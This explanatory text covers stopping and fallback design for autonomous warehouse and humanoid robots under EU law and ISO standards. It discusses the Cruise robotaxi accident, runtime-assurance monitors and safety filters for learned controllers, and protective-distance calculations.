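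A backup keeps the robot working, for example when a second scanner takes over from a dirty one, while a fail-safe plan stops the task in an orderly way. *Recital 75*, on Mishcon de Reya's site, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that safely interrupt operation when certain anomalies occur or when the system is outside predetermined boundaries. The warehouse robot would be outside its boundaries if it rolled through an open loading door onto a wet yard.

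Article 15(4) uses the word "may" for fail-safe plans, so a provider without one is not automatically in breach. The provider would still need another way to make the system as resilient as possible, and it is hard to think of one for a robot that moves among people.

Section 1.2.4 of the Machinery Regulation's Annex III requires a control that brings the machine safely to a complete stop and takes priority over the start controls. Once stopped, the machine must cut the energy to its actuators, the motors and other parts that produce movement. If the work calls for a stop without cutting this energy, the control system must monitor and maintain the standstill.

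The machine also needs at least one emergency stop device, unless one would not reduce the risk. The device must work in every operating mode. Where necessary, it must trigger "safeguard movements", such as opening a gripper that has closed on a hand, or allow someone to trigger them. If machines work together, the stop controls must also halt related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running, such as a conveyor pushing boxes onto a stopped robot.

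However, section 3.3.3 of the same annex exempts "the travelling function" from section 1.2.4. The detailed stopping rules therefore cover the warehouse robot's arm but not its wheels. For the wheels, the manufacturer must ensure safe slowing, stopping, braking and immobilisation in all the load, speed, ground and gradient conditions it allows for. Section 3.3.3 also requires a braking device for the driver, but an autonomous robot has no driver.

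Read literally, the Regulation does not require an emergency stop button that stops an autonomous robot's wheels. A manufacturer would be unwise to rely on this, because anyone who pressed a button that stopped the arm would expect the base to stop too, and section 1.2.1 still requires that nothing impede the manual stopping of moving parts.

### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, an international standard on the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power. DGUV's *Industrial robots*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes three categories:

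- **Category 0:** the machine cuts the power to its actuators immediately, and mechanical brakes or friction bring it to a halt.
- **Category 1:** the machine brakes under control with the power on, then cuts the power once it has stopped.
- **Category 2:** the machine brakes under control and leaves the power on.

A category 0 stop depends on the fewest parts, but according to DGUV, braking this way wears out the mechanical brakes and so makes the machine less safe over time. A category 1 stop causes less brake wear but relies on drive electronics that are not normally suitable for safety functions. If they fail as the stop begins, the motors may keep running or even accelerate. DGUV considers this unlikely, but engineers still add a reliable timer that cuts the power after a set period.

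The warehouse robot needs one second and 75 centimetres to brake from its full speed of 1.5 metres per second. Suppose the timer allows 1.2 seconds and the electronics fail at the start, so the robot does not slow down. It travels 1.8 metres before the timer cuts the power, then another 75 centimetres if the mechanical brakes are equally strong, for a total of 2.55 metres. Newer control systems also monitor deceleration. If such a system cut the power after 0.2 seconds because the robot was not slowing, the total would be 1.05 metres.

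### Who triggers a stop and who ends it

ISO 13850 is the international standard for emergency stops. According to *Safety of machinery*, a summary by the standards seller iTeh, a person must be able to trigger an emergency stop with a single action. The function must be available at all times and override all others. It keeps the machine stopped until someone deliberately resets the function, and the reset must not restart the machine. DGUV adds that restarting takes a separate start command. According to iTeh, the 2006 edition already limited emergency stops to categories 0 and 1.

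People also need to know which machines a button stops. A worker who sees a robot pin a colleague against a rack will hit the nearest button, which may be on a different robot. DGUV accepts separate emergency stop sections in large installations if the layout makes them recognisable, signs mark them and staff know what each button does. In the warehouse, a wall button that stops every robot in the aisle would be easier to use in a panic than a button on each robot.

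A protective stop can be category 0 or 1, or category 2 if a safety function monitors the standstill. The European Union allows a machine in automatic mode to restart by itself after a stoppage if this creates no hazard. The warehouse robot may therefore drive on when a worker has walked out of the scanner's range. But the scanner also detects nobody if the worker has climbed onto the base to free a jammed box. Automatic restart is safe only if sensors can detect anyone within the robot's reach.

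| Stop | Trigger | Power to the motors | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal stop | An operator or the robot's program | Off after standstill, or on if the control system monitors the standstill | A start command, or automatic if this creates no hazard |
| Protective stop | A safety function, such as the scanner | Off immediately or after standstill, or on with safe monitoring | Automatic if this creates no hazard, otherwise a start command |
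| Emergency stop | A person | Off immediately or after standstill | A reset of the device, then a separate start command |

### How reliable a stop must be

ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of safety functions in performance levels from a, the lowest, to e. The grade depends mainly on the average probability per hour of a dangerous failure, one that disables the function. At level d, this probability is below one in a million. If each of the twelve warehouse robots runs for 6,000 hours a year, a stop function that barely meets level d would fail dangerously about once every 14 years across the fleet. Such a failure injures someone only if they need the stop before a self-test or a technician finds the fault.

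Engineers choose the required level based on how severe an injury could be, how often and how long people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from the US workplace safety agency, uses the same factors. The warehouse robot's arm could crush a hand, and people work near it all day. Its stop must meet level d if the arm moves slowly enough for them to step back, or the more reliable level e if they would have almost no chance of avoiding injury.

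DGUV's guide follows an older edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. That edition normally required performance level d and a structure that a single fault cannot disable. This usually means two channels that check each other and can each stop the robot.

The scanner's performance level shows how reliably it triggers a stop when something enters the plane it scans, but not whether that plane is in the right place. The AI person detector can run on faultless hardware and still miss someone who is crouching. According to DGUV, a robot's ordinary task program does not normally meet the safety requirements, so an independent two-channel system has to protect people from the program's errors. The case for such a system is even stronger when the program is a learned controller.

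### When stopping is dangerous

A stop can work as designed and still leave the robot in a dangerous condition. A humanoid is the clearest example because it stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors, so the robot can no longer balance. If a humanoid 1.7 metres tall toppled like a stiff pole, its head would hit the floor at about seven metres per second, and it could strike someone standing a metre and a half away. With limp joints it might crumple instead, but the person pressing the button can't control how it falls.

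A category 1 stop is better, because the humanoid can kneel or sit down before it loses power. The Regulation's phrase "safeguard movements" seems to allow this. But the robot keeps moving while it kneels, near someone who may have pressed the button because it was moving. A category 2 stop lets the humanoid stand and balance, but if it shifts its feet to stay upright, it is not really at a standstill.

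Neither option helps if the battery fails or the fault is in the balance software. Under section 1.2.6 of Annex III, a loss of power must not lead to hazardous situations. The manufacturer may therefore need a reserve battery, joints that lower the body slowly without power, or a zone around the robot that people cannot enter.

A robot arm may also need power to hold itself up. OSHA warns that a leaking hydraulic line can cause an arm to drop onto a worker. Electric arms commonly use a brake that a spring closes and electric power holds open, so a power cut locks the joint. The gripper needs similar protection, because a suction cup drops its load when its pump stops and its vacuum reserve runs out.

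A care robot that stops while moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair needs to do more than hold on, because the patient cannot stay suspended. The safe state is the patient lying on the bed or sitting in the chair, so the robot needs enough reserve energy to move the patient there or a manual release that a nurse can operate. Locked brakes can also keep a worker's hand pinned against a rack. According to iTeh, an emergency stop must not impair devices for releasing trapped people.

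If a warehouse robot stops in a fire exit, its scanner may prevent it from moving while people are rushing past. A remote supervisor may move it to a safe position, but clearing twelve robots at 30 seconds each takes six minutes. It is better to mark exits as zones where robots may not stop, and to let a robot enter one only if the space beyond is free. Because a robot can still break down there, it also needs a brake release so that people can push it aside.

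A remote stop command cannot reach a robot that has lost its radio connection. The control room therefore sends a regular signal while everything is normal, and the robot stops if it no longer receives the signal. Section 3.3.3 requires remote-controlled machines to stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. If the warehouse robot waits half a second for the signal, it travels 75 centimetres before braking and 1.5 metres in total. While the connection is down, the supervisor cannot see whether the arm is blocking a walkway, so the robot must be able to reach a safe state without help.

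### The unfinished standard for balancing robots

No standard yet specifies how a humanoid robot should stop. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks (ISO 3691-4) excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and the standard for service robots (ISO 13482) does not cover industrial workplaces. *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather's presentation for the standards organisation ASTM, also lists dynamic stability among the risks that existing standards do not cover.

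The proposal led to ISO 25785-1, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) lists as a committee draft. At this stage, national standards bodies comment on the draft before the wider enquiry vote. It covers industrial mobile robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. A second part will cover integrating them into a workplace.

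The standard applies only where public access is restricted or excluded, so it will not cover a humanoid in a shop. A new edition of ISO 13482, which covers service robots in personal and commercial use, is in its final approval phase. Another ISO draft covers industrial mobile robots that do not balance actively, but excludes driverless trucks. The warehouse robot's manufacturer will have to work out which of these two standards covers its robot.

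DIN, the German standards body, lists a project that started in March 2026 to adopt ISO 25785-1 as a European standard. Until the Commission cites that standard in the Official Journal, a company that sells a humanoid robot must itself show that the robot's emergency stop does not create more danger than it removes.

### The Cruise accident

In October 2023, a robotaxi in San Francisco injured a pedestrian during a manoeuvre meant to make it safer. Road vehicles fall under different law and are excluded from the Machinery Regulation, but few fallback failures are as well documented. The operator, Cruise (2024), published a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

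On the evening of 2 October, a woman crossing against the signal stopped in the lane next to the robotaxi's. A human-driven Nissan hit her at about 35 kilometres per hour and threw her into the robotaxi's path, where she landed 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi reached her. The robotaxi began to brake a quarter of a second before the impact and struck her at about 30 kilometres per hour. Its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped with her underneath 1.78 seconds after the impact.

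The robotaxi's software then misjudged the collision. Just before the impact, its laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, whereas the software's response to this kind of side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the software did not accept the position because of an error in its map.

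The robotaxi moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping. It dragged the woman about six metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour, although a side camera showed her legs throughout. Her body resisted the movement and made a wheel slip, which eventually triggered another stop. The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her as far as 30 metres.

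The robotaxi pulled over to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that the risk need not be minimal, despite the name. Pulling over makes sense after an ordinary breakdown, because other cars might hit a vehicle standing in traffic, but it was about the worst thing the robotaxi could do with a person underneath.

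Cruise also had a five-level plan for malfunctions. At the mildest level, the car finished its shift. At the second, it could complete its trip under stricter limits and return for repair. At the third, it pulled over. At the fourth, it slowed to a stop while steering away from places such as intersections. At the most severe level, it stopped quickly in its lane.

These levels depend on how well the car can still drive. They offer little protection when the car works properly but its software is wrong about its surroundings. According to Koopman, Exponent identified no hardware or software failure behind the accident.

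Koopman and Exponent differ on the first impact. Exponent calculated that braking 0.78 seconds beforehand would have avoided it, but doubted that a reasonable human driver could have braked in time. Koopman argues that a computer should have. They largely agree about the second movement. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating. Koopman thinks the robotaxi should at least have required an override from its remote assistance team before moving again. The team connected only when the robotaxi was already pulling over.

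Standing still was not a safe state for long either, because the robotaxi finally stopped with a tyre on the woman's leg, and someone at the scene had to work out how to free her.

### A graded fallback plan for the warehouse robot

The accident suggests two rules for the warehouse robot. It should move less when its information about its surroundings is less reliable, and after possible contact with a person it should not move until someone has checked the scene. The table below gives an illustrative plan. If two triggers occur together, the one lower in the table takes priority.

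| Trigger | Action | State reached | Who may restart the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun makes the person detector unreliable | Slow to 0.3 metres per second and fold the arm | Still working at low speed | No restart needed; full speed returns after the detector passes a self-test |
| The scanner detects something close | Protective stop, category 2 | Standing, load held, standstill monitored | The robot, once the area is clear and nobody can be within reach undetected |
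| The learned controller behaves abnormally, but the scanner and brakes work | A simpler, verified controller drives slowly to the nearest parking bay | Parked, arm lowered | The supervisor, after checking the cause and the live picture |
| A fire alarm sounds | Leave any exit zone slowly, then stop | Standing clear of the exits | The warehouse's safety manager, after the all-clear |
| The radio link is silent for half a second | Category 1 stop | Standing, brakes on, load held | The supervisor, once the live picture is back |
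| The scanner develops a fault | Category 1 stop | Standing, power off, brakes on, load held | A technician, after the repair |
| The robot may have touched a person | Category 1 stop and no further movement | Standing, load held, arm ready for manual release | A trained worker who has looked around and under the robot |
| Someone presses an emergency stop | Category 1 stop and no further movement | Standing, load held, arm ready for manual release | A trained worker, who checks the area, resets the button and gives a separate start command |

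At 0.3 metres per second, the robot needs only three centimetres to brake, so it can keep working while the detector is unreliable. After a controller fault, it may drive to a parking bay because the scanner still works. After a radio failure, it stays where it is because the Regulation does not allow it to operate without an active supervisory function. Planners should therefore keep exit zones away from spots with poor reception.

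The order is debatable, because under the plan a robot that hits someone in a fire exit during an evacuation would stay there and block the way. But people at the scene can see whether anyone is trapped and push the robot aside, whereas its software might make the same mistake the robotaxi's software did.

Detecting contact is the hardest part. The robot could use pressure-sensitive bumpers, unexpected force in the arm and wheel slip, but a box caught on shrink-wrap can produce similar signals. In San Francisco, wheel slip registered 3.8 seconds after the impact, and the resulting stop began two seconds later. The warehouse robot should stop at the first unexplained slip, even though this will cause false alarms. If each of the twelve robots raises one false alarm per shift and each check takes five minutes, the checks will take an hour of staff time per shift.

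## Switching from a learned controller to a fallback controller

In the plan for the warehouse robot, a simpler, verified controller drives the robot to a parking bay when the learned controller behaves abnormally. The switch must happen while the simpler controller can still prevent an accident. In this approach, which engineers call runtime assurance, software checks the learned controller's commands while the robot is working and replaces or corrects any that could lead to danger. In the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, a verified fallback controller takes over completely.

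Training a model to behave safely does not remove the need for such checks. *CarryOn* (2026) tested a robot foundation model, a large model that turns images and instructions into actions, after other researchers had trained it on 19,664 demonstrations of safe movement. The model still broke at least one safety constraint in 52.6% of simulated episodes.

### The parts of a Simplex design

A Simplex design has four parts. The learned controller proposes a command, such as a speed and a steering angle. The monitor predicts where that command would take the robot. The fallback controller always has its own command ready, and the switch sends one of the two commands to the motors. The fallback controller might simply brake or drive slowly along a known path, because it doesn't need to be good at the robot's usual task, such as fetching boxes.

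Engineers first proposed the Simplex architecture for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating their software during operation, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). Lui Sha, one of the architecture's originators, gives the Boeing 777 as an example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). He writes that sophisticated software normally flies the aircraft, while a second controller uses control laws from the older 747. The first controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the second can handle.

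The unverified controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a tight turn in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify. Faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple controller, the simple controller must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the design is meant to cover. For the warehouse robot, this probably means running the monitor and fallback controller on a separate computer. If they shared a processor with the learned controller, a program that froze could block the braking command.

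The main advantage of runtime assurance is that the safety argument does not depend on how the learned controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change the learned controller, which would help a manufacturer that retrains its model every month. However, they do not think runtime assurance replaces the need for some confidence in the learned controller.

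### The switching rule

An accident can become unavoidable before it happens. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which no controller could stop in time. The safe set therefore contains only states, such as combinations of position and speed, from which the fallback controller can prevent an accident indefinitely.

The learned controller may act only if, after the next control cycle, the fallback controller can still keep the robot inside its safe set. In symbols, if x is the robot's current state, u the proposed command, F(x, u) the predicted state one cycle later and S the safe set, the command may run only if F(x, u) is in S. The robot must also avoid the hazard during the cycle. If the command fails the test, the fallback controller acts immediately.

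If the robot starts inside the safe set, this rule keeps it there whatever the learned controller proposes. In each cycle, the robot either runs a command that keeps it in the set or switches to the fallback controller, which by definition does the same.

Suppose a robot is driving at 1.5 metres per second towards the edge of a loading ramp. It brakes at 3 metres per second squared, twice as hard as the warehouse robot, and the monitor checks it every 0.1 seconds. The robot travels 0.15 metres between checks and needs 1.5² / (2 × 3) = 0.375 metres to brake, a total of 0.525 metres. If a check finds the robot closer to the edge than that, the fallback controller must take over and brake at once, because by the next check the robot would be too close to stop in time.

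If the robot is 0.60 metres from the edge at one check, the learned controller may continue. At the next check the robot is 0.45 metres away, so the fallback controller brakes and the robot stops 0.075 metres short of the edge. A simpler monitor that compared only the current distance with the braking distance would let the robot continue at 0.45 metres. At the next check the robot would be 0.30 metres from the edge, too close to stop in time.

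The learned controller may keep control of a robot moving at constant speed v if the robot's distance d from the edge satisfies d ≥ 0.1v + v²/6. At half speed, the robot may come within 17 centimetres of the edge before the switch. The limit also depends on the command. If the learned controller proposes to slow down at 1.5 metres per second squared, it may keep control until the edge is about 45 centimetres away, because the robot will be slower at the end of the cycle.

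The calculation includes no margin for error. A wet floor that halves the braking force raises the limit from 0.525 to 0.90 metres, and brakes that respond 0.1 seconds late add another 0.15 metres. The calculation also assumes that the hazard stands still, but a person can walk towards the robot while it brakes.

### What monitors can check

The ramp monitor checks a physical limit, but engineers can also monitor the sensors or the learned controller for signs of trouble.

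| What the monitor checks | What it could catch in the warehouse | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits on speed, distance, force or arm height | The robot is too fast to stop before the ramp | A hazard that nobody has put on the map |
| Disagreement between sensors | The scanner detects an object where the cameras show an empty aisle | A worker whom both fail to detect |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Snow has blown in through the loading door | A mistake in an ordinary-looking scene |
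| The model's own uncertainty | The controller keeps changing its plan for passing a pallet | A confident mistake |

Disagreement between sensors is most useful when the sensors work differently. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicating software does little against design faults that the copies share, a common problem with learned components. Two camera models trained on similar images might both miss a crouching worker, but a laser scanner is less likely to fail for the same reason.

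Monitoring the learned controller itself can work well. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, which checks whether planned actions remain consistent and uses a vision-language model to monitor the task. It needs only examples of successful runs and a description of the task. In simulated and real tests, it detected over 97% of unknown failures by diffusion policies, which are learned controllers that generate movements by refining random noise.

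Detecting 97% of failures is impressive, but it is not enough for a safety function on its own. If the twelve warehouse robots together make 720 picks an hour and 1% of picks fail, the monitor will miss a failure about every five hours. Most of those failures would be harmless, such as a box left on the wrong shelf, but a stop function at performance level d has to be far more reliable than this monitor.

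A monitor's timing matters as much as its detection rate. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) judges monitors by how often they raise false alarms on successful runs and how late they detect failures. An alarm after the box has fallen may count as a detection, but it comes too late for a fallback. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) note that most monitors estimate risk from the current scene or the controller's internal signals. Their monitor also predicts the consequences of the proposed action, which is closer to what the switching rule requires.

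A learned monitor can still be useful alongside conventional safety limits. The factory robot in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) uses a learned model of its three-dimensional surroundings to choose between normal speed, reduced speed and a protective stop. The researchers chose this approach because two-dimensional laser scanners often slow or stop robots unnecessarily in tight spaces. If the model fails to detect someone, the robot still has speed limits and a built-in function that stops it after a collision.

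It seems sensible to base the final switch on physical limits, which engineers can calculate and test, and to let the other monitors trigger milder responses earlier. For example, an unfamiliar image could make the warehouse robot slow down, but the switch that stops it before the ramp would depend on physical limits.

### Correcting commands with control barrier functions

Switching to the fallback controller is abrupt and discards the learned controller's whole command, even if only part of it is dangerous. A less abrupt method changes the command only as much as safety requires. It uses a control barrier function h, which is positive while the robot is safe and falls to zero at the boundary of the safe set.

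The filter limits how fast h can fall, and this limit tightens as the boundary gets closer. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple form of the limit, in which the rate of change of h must be at least −k × h, where k is a constant that engineers choose. The filter picks the command closest to the learned controller's proposal from those that meet this condition.

For the ramp, h can be the robot's distance from the edge, in which case the filter limits the robot's speed toward the edge to k times that distance. With k = 2 per second, the limit is 1.5 metres per second at 0.75 metres from the edge, 0.6 at 0.30 metres and 0.1 at 0.05 metres. The filter intervenes earlier than the switch would, but it slows the robot gradually and still lets it drive along the edge.

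The constant k must be small enough for the robot's brakes, which can slow it by at most 3 metres per second squared. With k = 2, the robot never needs to brake harder than that. With k = 10, the filter would leave the robot at full speed until it was 15 centimetres from the edge, too close for any correction to stop it in time.

Sometimes no command satisfies all the conditions, for example when a pallet blocks the way forward and a worker is approaching from behind. The filter then needs a fallback controller. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes predictive safety filters, which combine filtering with fallback control. They check whether a command leaves the robot a feasible backup movement to a safe state. If it does not, they select the closest command that does.

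Engineers could also mix the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback controller more weight as danger approaches. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) warn in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the two commands can cancel each other out. For example, if one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the averaged command drives the robot into the post.

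### Experiments on real robots

The best results near people come from Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*. They tested a Franka robot arm on three tasks: sorting blocks while a person removed some, taking blocks from a moving hand, and putting a fork into a mouth. In the feeding trials they counted, the mouth was a hole in a printed face. Diffusion policies controlled the arm in all three tasks, as did SmolVLA, a small robot foundation model, in the handover task.

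The safeguard applies the switching rule with braking as the fallback. It checks each planned movement, together with a stop along the same path, against every position a person could reach while the arm moves and stops. If the check fails, the arm carries out the last stop that passed.

The robot was counted as unsafe whenever the person could have reached the arm while it had too much energy, whether or not the two touched. Without the safeguard, the robot was in an unsafe state 56% of the time on average. With it, unsafe time fell to zero and the success rate rose from 79% to 80%. For SmolVLA, unsafe time fell from 41% to zero and the success rate rose from 77% to 80%.

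Each success rate comes from 30 trials, so a difference of one or two percentage points means little. Thirty trials without a violation would also be weak evidence by themselves, since a system with a violation in one trial out of ten would still complete 30 trials without one about 4% of the time. The mathematical argument that a verified stop is always available is stronger evidence, but it assumes that the sensors locate people within a known error and that people do not move faster than a set limit.

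*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) tests a barrier-function filter on π0.5, a larger robot foundation model. The filter guards the gripper, wrist and forearm, and tracks one hazard with a camera. A real SO-101 arm attempted each of four tasks four times with the filter and four times without it. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 attempts with the filter and 13 without it. The reduction in contacts is large, but the difference of two completions could easily be chance.

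This filter has a serious weakness as a safety measure. If it finds no command that satisfies its conditions, it logs the event and runs the learned controller's original command, leaving the robot unprotected. Agarwal presents the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee, and suggests adding safe fallback behaviour.

Jäger and colleagues tested a full Simplex design on a wheeled robot for pavement deliveries. The robot had to stay within one metre of its path. The fallback was a simple path-following controller, and they made the main controller fail by reversing its steering. In simulations that matched their mathematical model, predicting one 0.05-second cycle ahead kept the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs. Predicting one cycle ahead did not keep the real robot within the limit when it drove in circles at one metre per second.

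| Prediction | Fallback interventions | Violations of the one-metre limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cycle (0.05 s) | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 5 cycles (0.25 s) | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 10 cycles (0.5 s) | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 15 cycles (0.75 s) | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The figures, which combine three curves with three choices of fallback controller, show why the one-cycle rule depends on accurate prediction. The researchers' model left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Predicting further ahead compensated for this, but it also means the main controller loses control earlier. If the robot at the ramp needed to predict 0.75 seconds ahead, it would have to switch 1.5 metres from the edge instead of 0.525 metres.

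Jäger and colleagues then let a neural network, trained on recordings of a person driving, steer the robot around an urban track with a prediction horizon of 12 cycles. Over three runs, the fallback controller intervened three times, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. These runs show that the design can work with a neural network, but how much danger it prevented is unknown because there were no runs without the fallback controller.

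### Why filters help some tasks and harm others

Römer and colleagues also tried a barrier-function filter on the sorting task. With the filter, the robot succeeded in 43% of trials, compared with 80% when it braked along its own path. The filter pushed the arm away from the person into positions that the learned controller's training demonstrations had not covered, and the controller often failed to recover.

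Hu and colleagues found the opposite effect on task success in simulation. Their filter raised the share of collision-free episodes with π0.5 from 17.1% to 68.9% and the share of completed tasks from 57.8% to 67.5%. The arm did drift into unfamiliar positions after avoiding an obstacle, but the filter helped on balance because collisions often ruined the task.

This is probably because the obstacles behaved differently. An arm that brakes for a person reaching for a block can soon resume its work when the person moves away, but an arm that can only brake will wait indefinitely in front of a carton. Römer and colleagues leave static obstacles to future work. A warehouse robot meets both kinds of obstacle, so it might brake for people and plan a new route around pallets.

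Filters also intervene more often than one might expect of a fallback. In Agarwal's simulations, the filter corrected about a quarter of all commands. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) reports that a filter on a real humanoid changed 8.45% of the operator's eligible commands in one configuration and 26.78% in another. Developers should therefore train and test a learned controller with its filter switched on.

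### Where the guarantee can fail

The monitor needs an accurate location for the hazard. If the ramp edge is on a map and the robot's position is known to within five centimetres, engineers can allow for the error by adding five centimetres to the switching distance. If a learned camera model has to recognise the ramp, the proof holds only when the model recognises it correctly. In Agarwal's simulations, the software that named the hazard made the filter guard against the wrong object in 6 of 624 episodes, and this fault was not visible in the average collision rate.

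Hu and colleagues blame perception for most of their remaining collisions, and note that parts of the arm were also unprotected. But better perception may not be enough. In one set of simulations by Agarwal, the hazard was disturbed in 46.0% of episodes without a filter and 22.4% with one. Giving the filter the hazard's exact shape and movement reduced this only to 18.4%. Simplifications in the model of the arm's own movement probably explain some of the remaining disturbances.

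The fallback controller also has to cope with whatever the learned controller was doing. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied robot foundation models modified to suppress a forbidden task. In simulation, some of these models did not turn on a stove when they controlled the robot from the start, but turned it on every time when they took over midway from the original model. Other models left their task unfinished but dropped the bottle the robot was holding.

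Liu and colleagues then trained a model to hold still whenever it took over a forbidden task. The new model completed the task in 1.3% of episodes, compared with 99.7% for the original model, and dropped nothing. Holding still is a useful skill for a learned controller, but this model is not a fallback controller in the Simplex sense because nobody has verified it.

For some robots, a verified fallback may not exist yet. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride. The paper could only use the longest measured stopping time, and it does not claim certified safety for the complete robot. For such a robot, the 0.375 metres for braking in the ramp calculation would have to be estimated from tests because engineers could not derive it.

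Switching back and forth between controllers is also a hazard. Suppose the robot at the ramp returns to its learned controller as soon as the rule allows. After the switch at 0.45 metres, it brakes for 0.3 seconds, which slows it to 0.6 metres per second and leaves it 13.5 centimetres from the edge. The rule then permits another cycle at that speed, so the learned controller drives on for 0.1 seconds before the fallback controller brakes again. The robot still stops in time, but the jolts could topple a tall load.

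Engineers prevent repeated switching between the two controllers by making the condition for returning stricter than the condition for leaving, a method called hysteresis. The robot might return to its learned controller only after it has backed a metre away from the edge. Jäger and colleagues also saw a danger in switching between two fallback controllers. In their tests with a ten-cycle prediction, all three violations occurred in the set-up with two fallback controllers, when the robot switched to the faster one during a recovery.

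### What the design could show under Article 15

A Simplex design fits Article 15(4) of the AI Act well because a verified controller that takes over is a fail-safe plan with a precise trigger. The provider could document the hazards it covers, the calculation behind each switching distance, and tests in which engineers deliberately made the learned controller fail. It could also show that the learned controller cannot change the switch, which would make the limits built-in constraints of the kind Recital 73 describes. Sharma and Pursiainen cite ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that discusses placing non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment.

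The monitor and fallback controller would need to be as reliable as any other safety function, which includes being fast enough. Jäger and colleagues' monitor took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds in the slowest case they measured, well within their 50-millisecond cycle. They call for a formal analysis of the timing because slower cases may be possible.

The design would provide little evidence of accuracy, which Article 15 also covers. A warehouse robot can stay in its safe set all day even if it always delivers the wrong box, or if it switches to its fallback controller every few minutes and spends most of its shift parked.

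People have to define the safe set, since the monitor doesn't check for any hazard they leave out. Someone at the manufacturer also has to choose the margins. After a switch, a supervisor or technician has to find out why it happened before the robot returns to normal work. If the logs show that switches near one loading door have doubled in a month, the cause might be a worn brake, a new floor coating or a faulty update to the learned controller. In each case, the fallback controller will stop the robot only while the fault stays within the controller's margin, so somebody needs to investigate before the fault exceeds it.

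## Keeping people safe nearby and what it costs in autonomy

Engineers protect people from nearby robots in two main ways. They keep the robot far enough away that it can stop before contact, or they limit the force of contact so that it does not injure anyone. The 2025 edition of the robot standard ISO 10218 covers both methods.

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2025 edition of the standard with the 2011 edition. The 2011 edition listed ways for robots to share space with people but left most of the details to a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066, which the 2025 edition absorbed. Anyone who follows the standard must now use its distance formula. The tables of force and pressure limits are still guidance, but measuring contact forces is compulsory.

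According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the Commission cited the European version in the Official Journal on 7 September 2026 under the old Machinery Directive. The European version therefore gives a presumption of conformity with the directive, but needs a new citation to do the same for the Machinery Regulation.

### A distance that depends on speed

In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops so that the gap between it and a person never falls below a protective distance. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the formula for constant speeds and steady braking:

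S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + v_r² / (2a) + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the robot's speed, and a is the robot's braking rate. T_r is the reaction time before the brakes act, and T_s is the braking time, v_r / a. C allows for a body part that reaches past the detection point before the sensor reacts. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

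ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of the warehouse robot's mobile base, but the calculation works for any moving machine. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and the three allowances add up to 0.3 metres. The robot has better brakes than before, which slow it by 3 metres per second every second.

| Part of the formula | What it covers | Robot at 1.5 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s |
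|---|---|---|---|
| v_h × (T_r + T_s) | The person's walk while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.12 m | 0.59 m |
| v_r × T_r | The robot's travel before it brakes | 0.30 m | 0.10 m |
| v_r² / (2a) | The robot's travel while braking | 0.38 m | 0.04 m |
| C + Z_d + Z_r | Reach and measurement errors | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Total | | about 2.1 m | about 1.0 m |

At full speed, the person's walking accounts for more than half of the distance. Weaker brakes therefore increase the distance in two ways, because the robot travels further before stopping and the person has more time to approach. With the brakes from the earlier examples, which are half as strong, the distance would be about 3.3 metres.

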